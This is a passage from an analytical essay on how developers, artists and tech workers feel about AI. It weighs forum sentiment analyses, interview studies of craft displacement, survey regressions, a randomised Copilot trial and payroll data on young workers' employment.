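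Some of that growth must come from more talk about AI. Doubling every year from February 2023 to February 2026 would be an eightfold rise. Over the same period, the share of new titles containing "AI" roughly tripled, from just over 5% to 15.9%, according to beekthos. Total pessimism would therefore have about tripled even if pessimism per post had stayed the same. The remaining increase fits with Perkel's result, but it comes from a half-joking project whose model may not score posts from 2012 and 2026 consistently.

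### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Classifier errors can distort both the level and slope of a trend line. Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, the Rogan–Gladen formula. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest can use it to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules.

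Suppose *p* is the true share of negative posts. The classifier correctly labels a fraction *r* of them as negative, and wrongly labels a fraction *f* of the other posts as negative. The share it reports is then

observed share = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

true share = (observed share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The press accounts of Perkel's analysis don't give error rates, so this example uses a hypothetical classifier that correctly labels 85% of negative posts and 85% of other posts. Then *r* is 0.85, *f* is 0.15, and the true share of negative posts is (observed share − 0.15) / 0.70.

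| 2025 | Labelled negative | True share with the invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 27% | 17% |
| Second quarter | 36% | 30% |
| Third quarter, to 15 August | 42% | 39% |

The true rise would be about 21 points rather than 15. In the first quarter, the classifier would find about 15 of the 17 negative posts in every 100, but would also mislabel about 12 of the other 83 as negative. Nearly half of the posts it labeled negative would therefore be mislabeled. As negative posts became more common, mislabeled posts would make up a smaller share of those it labeled negative.

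The corrected level depends heavily on the error rates, which researchers estimate from a limited number of hand-labelled posts. If they had checked only 100 posts that weren't negative, *f* could easily be between 8% and 22%, and the true share in the first quarter could then be between 8% and 25%. The estimated rise varies much less, from 19 to 24 points, because the same error affects both the starting and ending shares.

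That only works if the error rates stay the same. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that errors can bias a result even when accuracy is high, and distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which push labels in a particular direction. A classifier might label neutral news about layoffs or security flaws as negative. If such news became more common, the share of posts labeled negative would rise even if people felt the same about AI.

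For this to explain the whole increase on Hacker News, the hypothetical classifier's false-alarm rate would have to rise from 15% to about 33% in two quarters. That is a large change, and I see no obvious cause for it.

Hand-labeling a fresh sample from each period guards against mistaking a change in the classifier's errors for a real change. Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating the error rates on posts from the same time as the data.

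### Trust and distrust on Reddit

A team at Drexel University did check its labels, and published enough detail for others to test the result. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) collected 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 subreddits, written between 30 November 2022 and 30 June 2025. They paid people to label a sample of 2,690 posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither, with five people reading each post. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the model that matched these labels best, then labelled the full collection.

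The study found trust in 31% of posts, distrust in 26%, both in 1% and neither in 41%. In most months, trust was between 30% and 35% and distrust between 20% and 30%. Trust rose in mid-2023, after the releases of GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 2, and distrust jumped around OpenAI's developer conference that November. Most people who expressed either view based it on their own use of AI. They wrote far more about whether the AI worked than about ethics or openness.

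The human readers often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.42, and all five gave the same answer for only a quarter of the posts that the team kept. The team threw out 463 posts, most of them presumably because no label had a majority. It had also picked most of the sample from posts that two other models agreed expressed trust or distrust. Both choices removed difficult cases, so GPT-5.1's error rate is probably higher on the full collection than the roughly 19% in the test.

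The model's main weakness was recognising posts that expressed no view. Of the about 74 such posts in the test, GPT-5.1 labelled 16 as trust and 11 as distrust. A similar correction to the one above, with three categories instead of two and ignoring "both", gives roughly 23% trust, 18% distrust and 59% neither. These figures are rough because there were so few test posts, but trust is still slightly more common than distrust, and most posts probably take no side.

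*What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, Drexel University's summary of the study, suggests that "the public" remains divided, but the sample is much narrower than the public. The subreddit r/ChatGPT supplied 47% of the posts, and most of the other forums were also about AI. People who want nothing to do with AI are unlikely to spend time there, and users who give up on ChatGPT may leave.

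The study is also weak evidence about programmers as a group, since only 513 of its posts came from r/programming. GPT-5.1 sorted authors by type, and those it labeled software developers expressed more trust than distrust. But it could identify developers only from what they wrote, so a programmer who complained about ChatGPT without mentioning their job would probably be counted as an ordinary user.

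### Criticism of what, and by whom

Hacker News posts are generally negative. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach (2026) ran a classifier over 32,000 posts on all subjects and found almost 65% negative. The label covered scepticism about announcements, complaints about the industry and frustration with programming tools. Dubach notes that the classifier may be biased towards negative labels, though five other models also found more negative posts than positive ones.

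Comparing that figure with Perkel's 52% positive can't show that Hacker News likes AI better than most subjects, because the two analyses used different classifiers. A better test would run one classifier over both AI posts and all other posts. If negativity had risen equally in both during 2025, the change would reflect the site's general mood rather than its view of AI.

Negative posts also get more votes. They averaged 35.6 points, compared with 28 for all posts. If both averages cover the same sample, the remaining posts averaged only about 14. A few very popular posts get most of the points, so these averages may depend on a small number of posts. An analysis of the top ten, like Perkel's, measures what readers upvote, and those posts are probably more negative than the rest. Many of them are links to articles by people outside the community, and *How much of HN is AI?* (lcamtuf, 2026)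 reports that in February 2026 the AI stories at the top were often companies' own announcements.

A related problem is that a few people can write much of the text. If 90 members of a forum liked AI and each wrote one post a month, while ten disliked it and wrote ten posts each, 53% of the posts would be negative although only a tenth of the members were. If those ten people doubled their output the next month, the negative share would rise to 69% without anyone changing their mind. Counting each author once a month would solve this, but none of the trend lines above is known to do so.

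The most important ambiguity is whether a post is criticizing the technology, a particular product or the company behind it. The Drexel team told the people labeling posts to look for trust or distrust in generative AI "and the companies responsible for its development", so a post accusing OpenAI of greed and a post calling chatbots useless get the same label. Posts expressing distrust cited a general view of the companies more often than posts expressing trust did. One of the study's examples of distrust is a user asking why GPT-4 no longer follows simple instructions that had always worked. That person used GPT-4 regularly and wants it back the way it was. It would be a mistake to count such a post as opposition to AI, and a bigger mistake to count it as support for regulating AI.

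### Forums and surveys side by side

Top AI posts on Hacker News became more negative in 2025, but Stack Overflow's survey that year can't be used to confirm the trend. The survey ran from 29 May to 23 June, in the quarter when 36% of those posts were negative, and its published favourability towards AI dropped by 12 points. Most of that drop probably came from a change in who saw the question.

A year later, forum posts and surveys seem to disagree. By easygenes' measure, pessimism on Hacker News reached a record in spring 2026, but 62% of Stack Overflow's respondents that summer were favourable to AI tools. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which combines a survey of developers with records of their work, found 71% satisfied with AI coding tools and 11.3% dissatisfied. But forum posts cover layoffs, hype and company behaviour as well as coding assistants, so the better comparison is with *State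 of Devs 2026*, which asked about AI overall and found 39% negative. That is close to Perkel's 42%, but partly by coincidence, because the 39% is a share of people and the 42% is a share of posts.

The clearest survey evidence of a change during 2025 comes from the game industry, where the share calling generative AI's impact negative rose from 30% in the survey published in January 2025 to 52% in the one published in January 2026. The question was about AI's effect on a whole industry, which is closer to what people argue about on forums. This result makes the rise on Hacker News more believable, although game workers and Hacker News readers are different groups.

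Trust showed no lasting decline on Reddit, but it fell by ten points among Stack Overflow's respondents in 2025. Much of that fall may come from who was asked. The steady trust on Reddit is only mild support for that explanation, because users of a ChatGPT forum could stay just as trusting while other developers lost faith.

Opinion in a forum can shift because new members bring different worries. Questioning the same people twice avoids this problem. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) did this with 95 developers. Daily use barely changed, from 57% to 61%, but the share who named maintainability (how easy code is to change later) as their top concern rose from 3% to 19%.

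Forum posts and surveys give very different pictures of how artists feel about AI. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 122,506 posts written in 80 creative subreddits between April 2022 and February 2025. The posts were mostly about how to use AI tools well, and discussion of ethics surged only around major events. Yet in Jiang and colleagues' survey, which began eight months after the last of those posts, 99% of professional artists disliked generative AI.

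The main reason is surely who was posting. Liu and colleagues included forums devoted to AI art and left out those where a search for "AI" turned up no real discussion of it. They also focused on themes related to learning about AI, which favours practical questions. A hobbyist who enjoys Midjourney may ask every week how to write a better prompt, but an illustrator who refuses to use it has no reason to ask.

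## What people say in interviews about losing their craft

Most developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey liked AI tools, but only 22% were happy at work. Interviews can help explain that combination. Two 2026 studies, each based on interviews with 21 people who make software, found that AI had unsettled them in ways that asking whether they liked the tools would not reveal.

### Six kinds of displacement

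For *Out of Place in My Own Work*, Russo (2026) interviewed software engineers in different roles and organisations and sorted their accounts by theme. Russo calls what they described "AI-induced displacement", meaning that AI tools unsettle engineers' sense of craft, identity and professional belonging. Russo's six dimensions of displacement follow, with examples from other studies, mostly Alami and colleagues' interviews at the Danish company.

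1. **Justifying AI's solutions.** Engineers adopt code they didn't work out for themselves. One had no idea how to make notifications work on both Android and iOS phones, and planned to have Claude propose a solution. That removed the stress of the task but left the question "Can I stand behind it?"
2. **Professional identity.** An engineer who had always identified with writing code said, "now I'm a software engineer who prompts an AI".
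3. **Ethical and professional standards.** Another felt that the company's duty to comply with rules on data and security was "clashing" with its push for more AI.
4. **Focus.** Engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* reach deep focus less often when they program with AI. Someone might, for instance, wait a few minutes for an agent, answer a message and come back having lost the thread.
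5. **Recognition and teamwork.** The same engineers also talk with their peers less often. At the Danish company, some people kept their AI experiments to themselves because they feared their colleagues' judgement.
6. **Meaning, and whether the career is worth continuing.** One engineer had worked hard at keyboard shortcuts and at finding the way around a large body of code, and felt that these skills "are not that important anymore".

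Only some of this is craft displacement. For instance, clearer rules might settle the conflict over ethical and professional standards even if AI kept writing all the code.

### One company after a year of AI

The company in the Danish study has about 1,200 employees and makes software for fields such as public health and taxation, where a failure can have legal consequences. It introduced AI tools in January 2025, dropped GitHub Copilot after three months because of poor code quality, and moved to Claude. It encouraged but did not require staff to use AI. About a year later, Alami and colleagues interviewed ten engineers, three architects, three testers and five managers, for about 50 minutes each.

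One interview study found five "psychological costs". The first, uncertainty distress, came from tools that changed faster than people could settle into a way of working. One participant spent free time trying to keep up with new models. The second, accountability anxiety, came from being responsible for code that an AI system wrote. An engineer said, "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong".

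The third problem, a heavier mental load, follows from the second. People who will take the blame for an error read the AI's output line by line, which is tiring. One engineer said that the work "would be a lot faster" if engineers weren't responsible for the code.

The last two problems concern the craft more directly. Craft identity disruption is the difficulty of remaining the same kind of professional when AI does the work that defined the profession. Erosion of meaning and satisfaction is the loss of pleasure and pride in the work itself. One engineer felt the final product was "something I didn't make anymore".

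Engineers reported the most costs. All ten mentioned four of the five costs, and seven mentioned the fifth, a heavier load. None of the managers or testers described craft identity disruption, and only one of the three architects did. All three testers reported uncertainty distress, partly because they struggled to find good uses for AI in testing.

Alami and colleagues suggest that the downsides grow the more AI takes over the activities through which people exercise their expertise. That is plausible, but the counts are weak support for it. Some of the ten engineers ran automated workflows of several steps, while at least one could do little more than experiment because of compliance rules, yet all ten reported the same four downsides. The counts might not show a difference even if there was one, because a passing remark counted as much as repeated complaints.

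People coped with the downsides of using AI in three ways. Some managed them by keeping control, for example by reviewing the AI's plan before it changed anything. Others reduced them, like the engineer who began each day by coding without AI because "if you don't use it, you lose it", and the participant who took pride in "delivering software, not delivering code". A third group accepted the downsides and carried on. When asked how to deal with the extra mental burden, one engineer said, "I don't. I just keep going".

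The first two ways of coping need some freedom at work, which employees under stricter orders might not have. The interviews cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether these methods work, for example whether an hour of manual coding a day preserves a skill.

Twelve participants later read a 15-page report of the findings and generally recognised their own experience in it. One said that people had talked about some of it "in the corridors and during lunches" but had never confronted it openly. Their agreement is decent evidence that the researchers understood what people told them, though it is easy to agree with a sympathetic summary.

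### Engineers who report gains

Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI itself, and some participants were delighted with it. Architects were among the most enthusiastic, because they could now build prototypes without waiting for a programmer. One described having "a developer in my back pocket". According to the study, the same architect also complained that AI was "taking away all the fun parts". A test engineer who used AI to find gaps in tests had no such regrets and said, "I really like working with it".

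For *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI*, Appiah (2026) interviewed 12 senior engineers in 2025 and described a move from "coder to conductor". The engineers focused less on writing code and more on strategy, and they judged their productivity by the impact of their work instead of how much they produced. AI gave them more autonomy but also made them anxious about losing their skills.

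Senior engineers may gain influence from AI and also miss the old job the most. Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, argues that the developers who benefit tend to be senior and to come from the Global North (richer countries). In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, the differences between working with and without AI were larger for more experienced engineers, who had spent years getting used to the older way of working.

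The Danish interviews provide little evidence about beginners, since 19 of the 21 participants had at least ten years' experience. The one junior engineer already limited their use of AI for fear of forgetting skills. Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024) found that AI had different effects on junior and senior engineers' sense of competence, autonomy and connection to others.

### Artists and writers

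None of the five drawbacks at the Danish company is lost income, probably because its staff are salaried. Artists and writers often sell their work piece by piece, so they notice sooner when buyers leave. In written comments to Jiang and colleagues, artists mention lost work, the use of pictures without permission, and refusal to use AI. But those comments come from a questionnaire, so nobody could ask the artists to explain further.

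Josh Comeau, who writes programming courses, describes a similar loss in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He had spoken to a few other course creators, and all of them had seen revenue fall by half or more as people turned to chatbots that use their work "without consent or compensation". A few conversations are weak evidence of a general trend, and fewer people may be buying programming courses for other reasons. Comeau's complaint about lost revenue is also separate from his complaint about consent and compensation. If AI companies asked his permission and paid him a fee, that would address the second complaint, but readers might still prefer the chatbot to the course.

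Programmers also object to AI using their work. Conffab's *We mourn our craft* (2026) quotes an essay by Nolan Lawson, who says he never asked for "a robot to consume every blog post and piece of code". Lawson also objects to programmers becoming like airport security officers, checking code for anything dangerous that AI may have added.

*Dream machine* relies partly on conversations with studio leaders for its account of which creative jobs AI is replacing, and concludes that voice work requiring acting craft is safe for now. Studio leaders know which roles they still pay for, but they can't speak for the actors on whether the work is still worth doing.

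### Six separate complaints

Programmers, artists and writers have at least six distinct complaints. The last column below is a judgement about what would help with each, which makes them easier to tell apart.

| Complaint | What it mainly concerns | What would ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Livelihood | More paid work, or compensation |
| Lost enjoyment | Craft | Time to do the skilled part by hand |
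| Skill that no longer earns respect | Status | Very little that anyone can order |
| Blame for code one did not write | Control | Time to check it, and clear rules about responsibility |
| Work used for training without consent | Control, and partly income | Permission and payment |
| Orders from managers to use AI | Control | Freedom to choose the tool for each task |

People can fear losing income before they start their careers. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 13 of 25 students said they had been discouraged from software engineering or development. One student, an intern, disagreed and said the field has too many areas for AI to replace them all.

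Enjoyment and respect are easy to confuse because people who are good at something usually get both. The engineer who was proud of keyboard shortcuts had lost some of each. But a programmer who codes alone at weekends can lose the enjoyment without losing anyone's respect, and the test manager who expected testers to be fired before architects was worried about standing. In *coders after ai*, Dash (2026) treats people who see coding as part of their identity separately, and argues that they may well come through the change but still find themselves somewhere they don't recognise.

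Blame and orders from managers both involve control, but an engineer who freely chooses to use AI still answers for its mistakes. Wespiser (2026), a software engineer, blames the tools less than employers, who expect "AI speed", shorten deadlines and monitor each person's output. The Danish company did not order staff to use AI, but one participant still thought people were "motivated to use AI by fear" because of talk of layoffs and the measuring of AI "maturity".

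Russo (2026) argues in *When engineers can direct AI, and when they cannot* that ordering engineers to use AI backfires, producing "nominal compliance paired with quiet evasion". The main evidence is Russo's earlier study of 283 practitioners, which found that engineers adopted AI tools that fitted the way they already worked, whether or not they thought the tools useful. Russo argues that orders ignore this fit and stop engineers from judging which tasks to trust AI with.

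The argument makes sense, but the studies Russo cites tested what predicts adoption, and Russo doesn't describe any comparison between companies that give such orders and companies that don't. One of the studies also fits poorly with the claim about usefulness. It found that the main drivers of adoption among 188 engineers were habit and "performance expectancy", roughly the belief that a tool will help one do the job better, which is very close to usefulness.

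### How far interviews can go

Interviews are good at finding how one thing may lead to another. The Danish engineers said that AI writes the code but they remain responsible for it, so they check everything and end the day more tired. Other research supports the first part of this explanation. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, 82% of participants spent less time writing code, and their attention moved towards checking it. Showing that the checking causes the tiredness would take a different study, perhaps one comparing teams given extra time for review with teams given no extra time.

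Interviews can't show how common a complaint is. Even if Alami and colleagues had picked their ten engineers at random, a complaint made by all ten could be shared by as few as about 70% of the company's roughly 600 engineers. But the ten volunteered, after the director of the company's AI programme passed on the invitation. People with complaints may have been keener to take part, or critics may have been reluctant to contact the person in charge of the programme, so the sample could include too many critics or too few.

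The questions also matter because the interviewers asked people about their concerns and how they felt about being responsible for code they hadn't written. One relevant remark was enough to count. The study set out to find costs, so it has no matching count of gains. A survey gives a better idea of how common these feelings are, and in JetBrains' 2026 survey, 46% of developers felt less ownership of their code.

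Interviews also can't show which complaint matters most. Some losses are easier to talk about than others, and an engineer who talks for half an hour about losing the joy of coding may eventually quit over pay. To compare the complaints, researchers could ask a large sample of developers to choose between jobs, such as one where they write a lot of code by hand and a higher-paid one where they review agents' work.

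## Statistical tests of what predicts attitudes

People in the interviews blamed AI for lost income, lost standing, orders from managers and less of the work they enjoyed. A large survey can test which of these complaints are associated with a low opinion of AI or pessimism about one's career, and an experiment can sometimes show whether one causes the other. So far, attitudes are most closely linked to whether people feel AI has made them more or less valuable as professionals. The best evidence of cause and effect is for the finding that developers tend to like AI coding tools more once they have tried them.

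### What a standardised coefficient measures

Regression is a way of predicting one thing from several others at once. To predict how optimistic people are about their careers, a researcher might fit an equation like

predicted optimism = *a* + *b*₁ × (view of AI) + *b*₂ × (seniority) + *b*₃ × (company size).

Here *b*₁ is the difference in optimism between two people who are one step apart in their view of AI and equal in seniority and company size. The *b*s can't be compared with each other, because a step up in seniority and a step up in company size are different things. Researchers therefore rescale each one by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the average:

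β = *b* × (standard deviation of the predictor) / (standard deviation of the outcome).

β is the standardised regression coefficient. If β is 0.39, two people who differ by one standard deviation on the predictor, and match on the other variables in the equation, differ by 0.39 standard deviations in predicted optimism. A β of zero means the variable adds nothing to the prediction once the others are known. The coefficient depends on which other variables the researcher included, and it doesn't show whether the predictor causes the outcome, the outcome causes the predictor, or something else causes both.

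### Amplified or diminished

Segal and Rachitsky (2026), in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, asked people how working with AI had changed the way they saw themselves as professionals. Of those who answered, 49% chose "amplified", meaning they could do more and better work. Another 27% felt "redefined", 14% "destabilized" and 5% "diminished", and 3% saw no change. In a regression, this answer was the best predictor of optimism about one's own career (β = 0.39) and of willingness to recommend the field to a friend (β = 0.60). It was a stronger predictor than role, seniority and company size combined.

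Segal and Rachitsky surveyed 5,920 people and analysed the 5,332 who were in work. They recruited through Rachitsky's newsletter on building technology products, so this is a self-selected sample of its readers. About 47% were product managers, who decide what a product should do and mostly don't write code. Engineers made up 13%, or about 670 people, and designers 8%. Only 5.5% were early in their careers.

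The result is weaker than it sounds. Someone who chose the "diminished" option, which describes feeling "less essential or less valuable", has already partly answered the question about career prospects. Each person also answered both questions on the same day, so a bad week could make both answers more negative.

It is also doubtful that the answer about AI beat every other variable. Segal and Rachitsky report that worry about layoffs was more closely correlated with career optimism than anything else they measured, at −0.47. When a regression has only two predictors, the gap between their coefficients is

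β₁ − β₂ = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other, and both predictors are scored so that higher values go with more optimism. The denominator is always positive, so the predictor with the higher correlation gets the larger coefficient. Layoff worry should therefore have come out ahead. Adding more predictors can upset that order, but the likelier explanation is that Segal and Rachitsky left layoff worry out of the regression.

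As a check, they also report that the gap in optimism between the "amplified" and "diminished" groups was about 1.55 standard deviations, nearly three times the gap between founders or executives and everyone else (0.56). But the two gaps aren't directly comparable, because the first is between the two ends of a scale and the second is between one group and all the rest. If the four answers from "diminished" to "amplified" are scored 1 to 4, the end groups are about 3.4 standard deviations apart on that scale, and 3.4 × 0.39 is already 1.3, so the 1.55 is mostly the same finding in another form.

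The main limitation of Segal and Rachitsky's analysis for explaining attitudes to AI is that it used people's answers about AI to predict how they felt about their careers, so it doesn't show why one person feels amplified and another diminished. Their breakdowns by role and company size give a few hints. Designers and researchers (who mostly study customers, not AI) were the most worried, and founders and executives the least. People at the largest companies were more likely to feel destabilised than people at the smallest (23% versus 15%). This suggests that control over one's work matters, which is also how Segal and Rachitsky explain founders' happiness.

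### Fear for the job and fear of the workload

In this survey, 22% of respondents worried about losing their job to AI. More worried that employers would expect more work for the same pay (51%), that they would get stuck at an unsustainable pace (46%), or that the quality of their work would fall (41%). In a separate survey by the organisers of Web Summit, a large technology conference, 59% of tech workers said AI had already increased their workload (Constantin, 2026, *AI workload rises for 59% in tech, Web Summit survey finds*).

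Layoffs in general worried people more than AI did. About 41% were at least moderately worried about a layoff in the next year. But people who said AI was taking over parts of their job were hardly more worried about layoffs than others. The correlation was 0.05, which is probably not pure chance in a sample this large, but it accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in worry.

The near-zero figure supports the distinction between craft displacement and fear for one's job, since half of respondents said AI was replacing parts of their work to at least a moderate extent. It could also result from two opposite effects that cancel out in the average. For example, a product manager who gives AI the weekly status report may feel safer, while a designer who gives it the first sketch may feel less safe.

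*How tech workers are feeling in 2026* also reports that the share of respondents with significant burnout rose from 45% to 56% in a year, while career optimism fell from 55% to 49%. Segal and Rachitsky compared only questions with matching wording, but they didn't survey the same people both years. Lenny's Newsletter's *How tech workers really feel about work right now* (2025) had more than 8,200 respondents, so the sample shrank by more than a quarter. If the rise in burnout came entirely from a change in who responded, burned-out readers would have to have become about 1.6 times as likely to respond, relative to other readers. That would be a big change in one year, even though a survey about how work feels might attract burned-out people.

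### Pressure from managers

Managers affect these feelings partly through how well they manage in general. In Segal and Rachitsky's data, how effective people considered their manager predicted burnout better than role, company size or feelings about AI did. Part of this link could run the other way, because burned-out people may judge their managers more harshly.

The second is pressure to use AI. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by Adaptavist, a software consultancy. Half used AI mainly to show management that they were adopting it, and 52% used it more than they needed to. AI use was becoming a formal measure of performance for 58%, and 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used AI instead of on the quality of their work. Another concern was job loss, with 37% worried about losing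 their job if they didn't use AI.

Some developers may fear their manager's view of AI more than AI itself, judging by the 15-point gap between that last figure and the 22% in the newsletter survey. But the two surveys asked different people, so the gap is weak evidence.

Segal and Rachitsky also grouped respondents by the emotions they reported about AI. One of the four groups, the "Resentful", made up 12% of the sample, and everyone in it had ticked "resentful—I feel pressured to use AI". This group was the least optimistic about their careers and the least likely to think AI was helping them. That fits the idea that being told to use AI makes people hostile to it, but the reverse is just as plausible, because someone who finds a tool useless will feel pressured by a request that an enthusiast barely notices. A company could test which is true by dropping its usage targets in a randomly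 chosen half of its teams, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Does using AI make people like it?

People who use AI more tend to like it more. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, daily AI users were more favourable towards AI than other respondents. In Lovato and colleagues' 2024 study, artists who had tried AI were less likely to see it as a threat. These associations alone don't show that hostility comes from unfamiliarity or that it will fade with practice.

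The alternative is reverse causation, in which people use a tool more because they already like it. This could easily produce the whole pattern in the Stack Overflow figures. In 2026, 62% of respondents were favourable, about 70% used AI daily, and 71% of the daily users were favourable. If 80% of the developers who like AI tools use them daily, and 53% of those who don't like them do so too, the result is these same figures, even if no developer has changed their mind. The 53% is easy to believe if half of developers use AI mainly for management's benefit.

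A third factor can also produce a link between using AI and liking it. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) reports a survey in which over half of creatives used AI, with higher adoption among those who could "afford to take the risk". Savings may make an illustrator both more willing to experiment with AI and less threatened by it.

A randomised trial separates these possibilities, because chance decides who uses the tool. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports one at a large software company, using an early version of GitHub Copilot. The researchers invited 10,000 randomly chosen engineers, of whom 228 qualified. At the start, 72% of those with experience of Copilot liked using it, compared with 43% of those without, which is the usual pattern. The researchers then randomly split the engineers without experience into two groups and gave only one group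 Copilot for three weeks.

Among the 35 engineers who used Copilot and finished the study, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72, a little below neutral, to 3.61, well above it. Agreement that the tools were useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Butler and colleagues reported no such rise among the 29 engineers who didn't use Copilot. Trust didn't change.

About a quarter of the engineers given Copilot in the trial never used it, and the comparison excludes them, although they may be the people who expected to dislike it. If their opinions stayed the same, the average rise among everyone given Copilot would be about 0.67 points instead of 0.89, which is still substantial. Participants also knew which group they were in, and most of the research team worked at Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot, so some engineers may have given more favorable answers out of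 politeness.

Still, this is the clearest evidence that using a coding tool makes developers like it more. Using it did not, however, change their trust in the code. Roughly 20% of both experienced and inexperienced engineers trusted it at the start of the trial, and three weeks of use made no difference.

More recent surveys do find a link between use and trust. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), trust rose with the intensity of agent use, though the trend was "not particularly strong". Experience may now build trust because coding agents are far better than the Copilot used in the trial, or developers who already trust agents may hand them more work. Among these developers, 58% were concerned about relying too much on AI, and this concern didn't vary with use.

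The trial covered only three weeks, but most developers have now used AI tools for years. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe questioned the same 95 engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, by which time the average number of AI tools per person had risen from 1.9 to 2.9. The engineers still thought AI made them more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, particularly their concentration and mental load. First impressions in October correlated at 0.30 with how disappointed the engineers said in April they would be to lose the tools, so early liking partly lasted but left most of the variation in later attitudes unexplained.

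This panel can't show what happens to people who try AI and give up, because it included only people who were using AI tools at both dates. It does show that continued use doesn't keep making the work feel better. *Evolving with AI* reports that 61% of developers relied on AI tools more than when they first adopted them, and 15% relied on them less. Reliance can therefore grow while the experience gets worse.

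The share of game workers who used generative AI held roughly steady while the share who called its impact negative rose sharply, so a change in use can't explain the shift. Practice also can't remove an objection unrelated to quality, such as that of the illustrator who tried Midjourney and gave it up over consent.

### Ownership and motivation

Recent experiments suggest that using AI can increase people's liking for the tool while reducing their enjoyment of the work. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) ran three experiments with 651 people in the United States and Britain, comparing how they felt about creative work made with and without AI's help. Participants reported less intrinsic motivation (the wish to do something for its own sake) for work made with AI. Carson and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that an AI model that supplies ideas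 and solves problems may leave people feeling less competent and less in control, even if the result is more creative.

Participants also felt that the AI-assisted work was less authentic and less connected to themselves, and they reported more guilt, shame and disgust about it. Carson and colleagues found that the sense that the work contained less of their love statistically accounted for part of the difference in authenticity, even after allowing for effort, uniqueness, quality and price. But people may say that a piece contains little love because it doesn't feel like theirs, and a statistical test can't show which perception led to the other when participants reported both at the same time.

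Reverse causation is also a risk, since people reflecting on past work may be comparing different kinds of project. Someone who writes birthday poems by hand and uses AI for product descriptions will report less love for the product descriptions, but would have loved them less even without AI.

Two experiments on other kinds of work found a similar loss of ownership. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), people did a professional analysis task with several designs of AI assistance. They felt about equally in control of the decisions in every condition, but those who worked with AI felt less ownership of the result than people in the comparison condition, "Reader". In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of AI-written goals and less commitment to them, whatever the goals' quality. How much ownership people felt at the start predicted whether they later acted on a goal.

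These results support the account of the engineer who, in an interview, called the final product "something I didn't make anymore". They also cast doubt on whether keeping a human in charge of decisions, as companies often promise, is enough to prevent this. In the analysis task, people kept their say in the decisions and still lost the feeling that the work was theirs.

Carson and colleagues cite an experiment by He (2026) in which experts lost more of their sense of ownership and agency than novices when they used AI, probably because AI replaced the skills and judgement their identity was based on. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that people who had used AI lost more motivation and became more bored afterwards than people who had relied on their own effort.

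None of these experiments shows that people who lose ownership turn against AI. An employee could feel less proud of a report without blaming anyone, and be glad of the time saved. To test for a link, researchers would need to measure participants' opinions of AI some weeks after such an experiment.

### What payroll records show

Employment records are an outside check on these fears. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company, for a fixed group of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure (how much of the work language models could do or speed up) and followed employment up to June 2026.

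Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. They summarise this as a 19% shortfall (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of the shortfall is growth that exposed occupations missed out on, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

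The employment gap for young workers came mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, with little sign of more dismissals. The gap was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly helps people do them. Base pay barely changed.

It is still unclear whether AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education and is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and it remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. The researchers call the patterns descriptive in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), and say that no single study can settle the question. SIEPR, a Stanford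 economics institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes research on the subject as being at a very early stage.

Tech workers' fears match these records quite well. Most people in the newsletter survey didn't expect to lose their own job to AI, and the payroll data show no general loss among experienced workers. They were much gloomier about beginners, and 53% gave low scores when asked whether they would recommend their field to a newcomer. Some of them probably wouldn't steer a newcomer away, because if Segal and Rachitsky followed the usual convention for such scores, the 53% includes anyone who answered 6 out of 10 or lower. One respondent felt safe personally but doubted they would ever again be in a position to hire and mentor new product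 managers, which is roughly what the records show.

Software practitioners also tend to expect AI to change their jobs more than replace them. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) found this across 38 countries, along with moderate concern about a shrinking job market.

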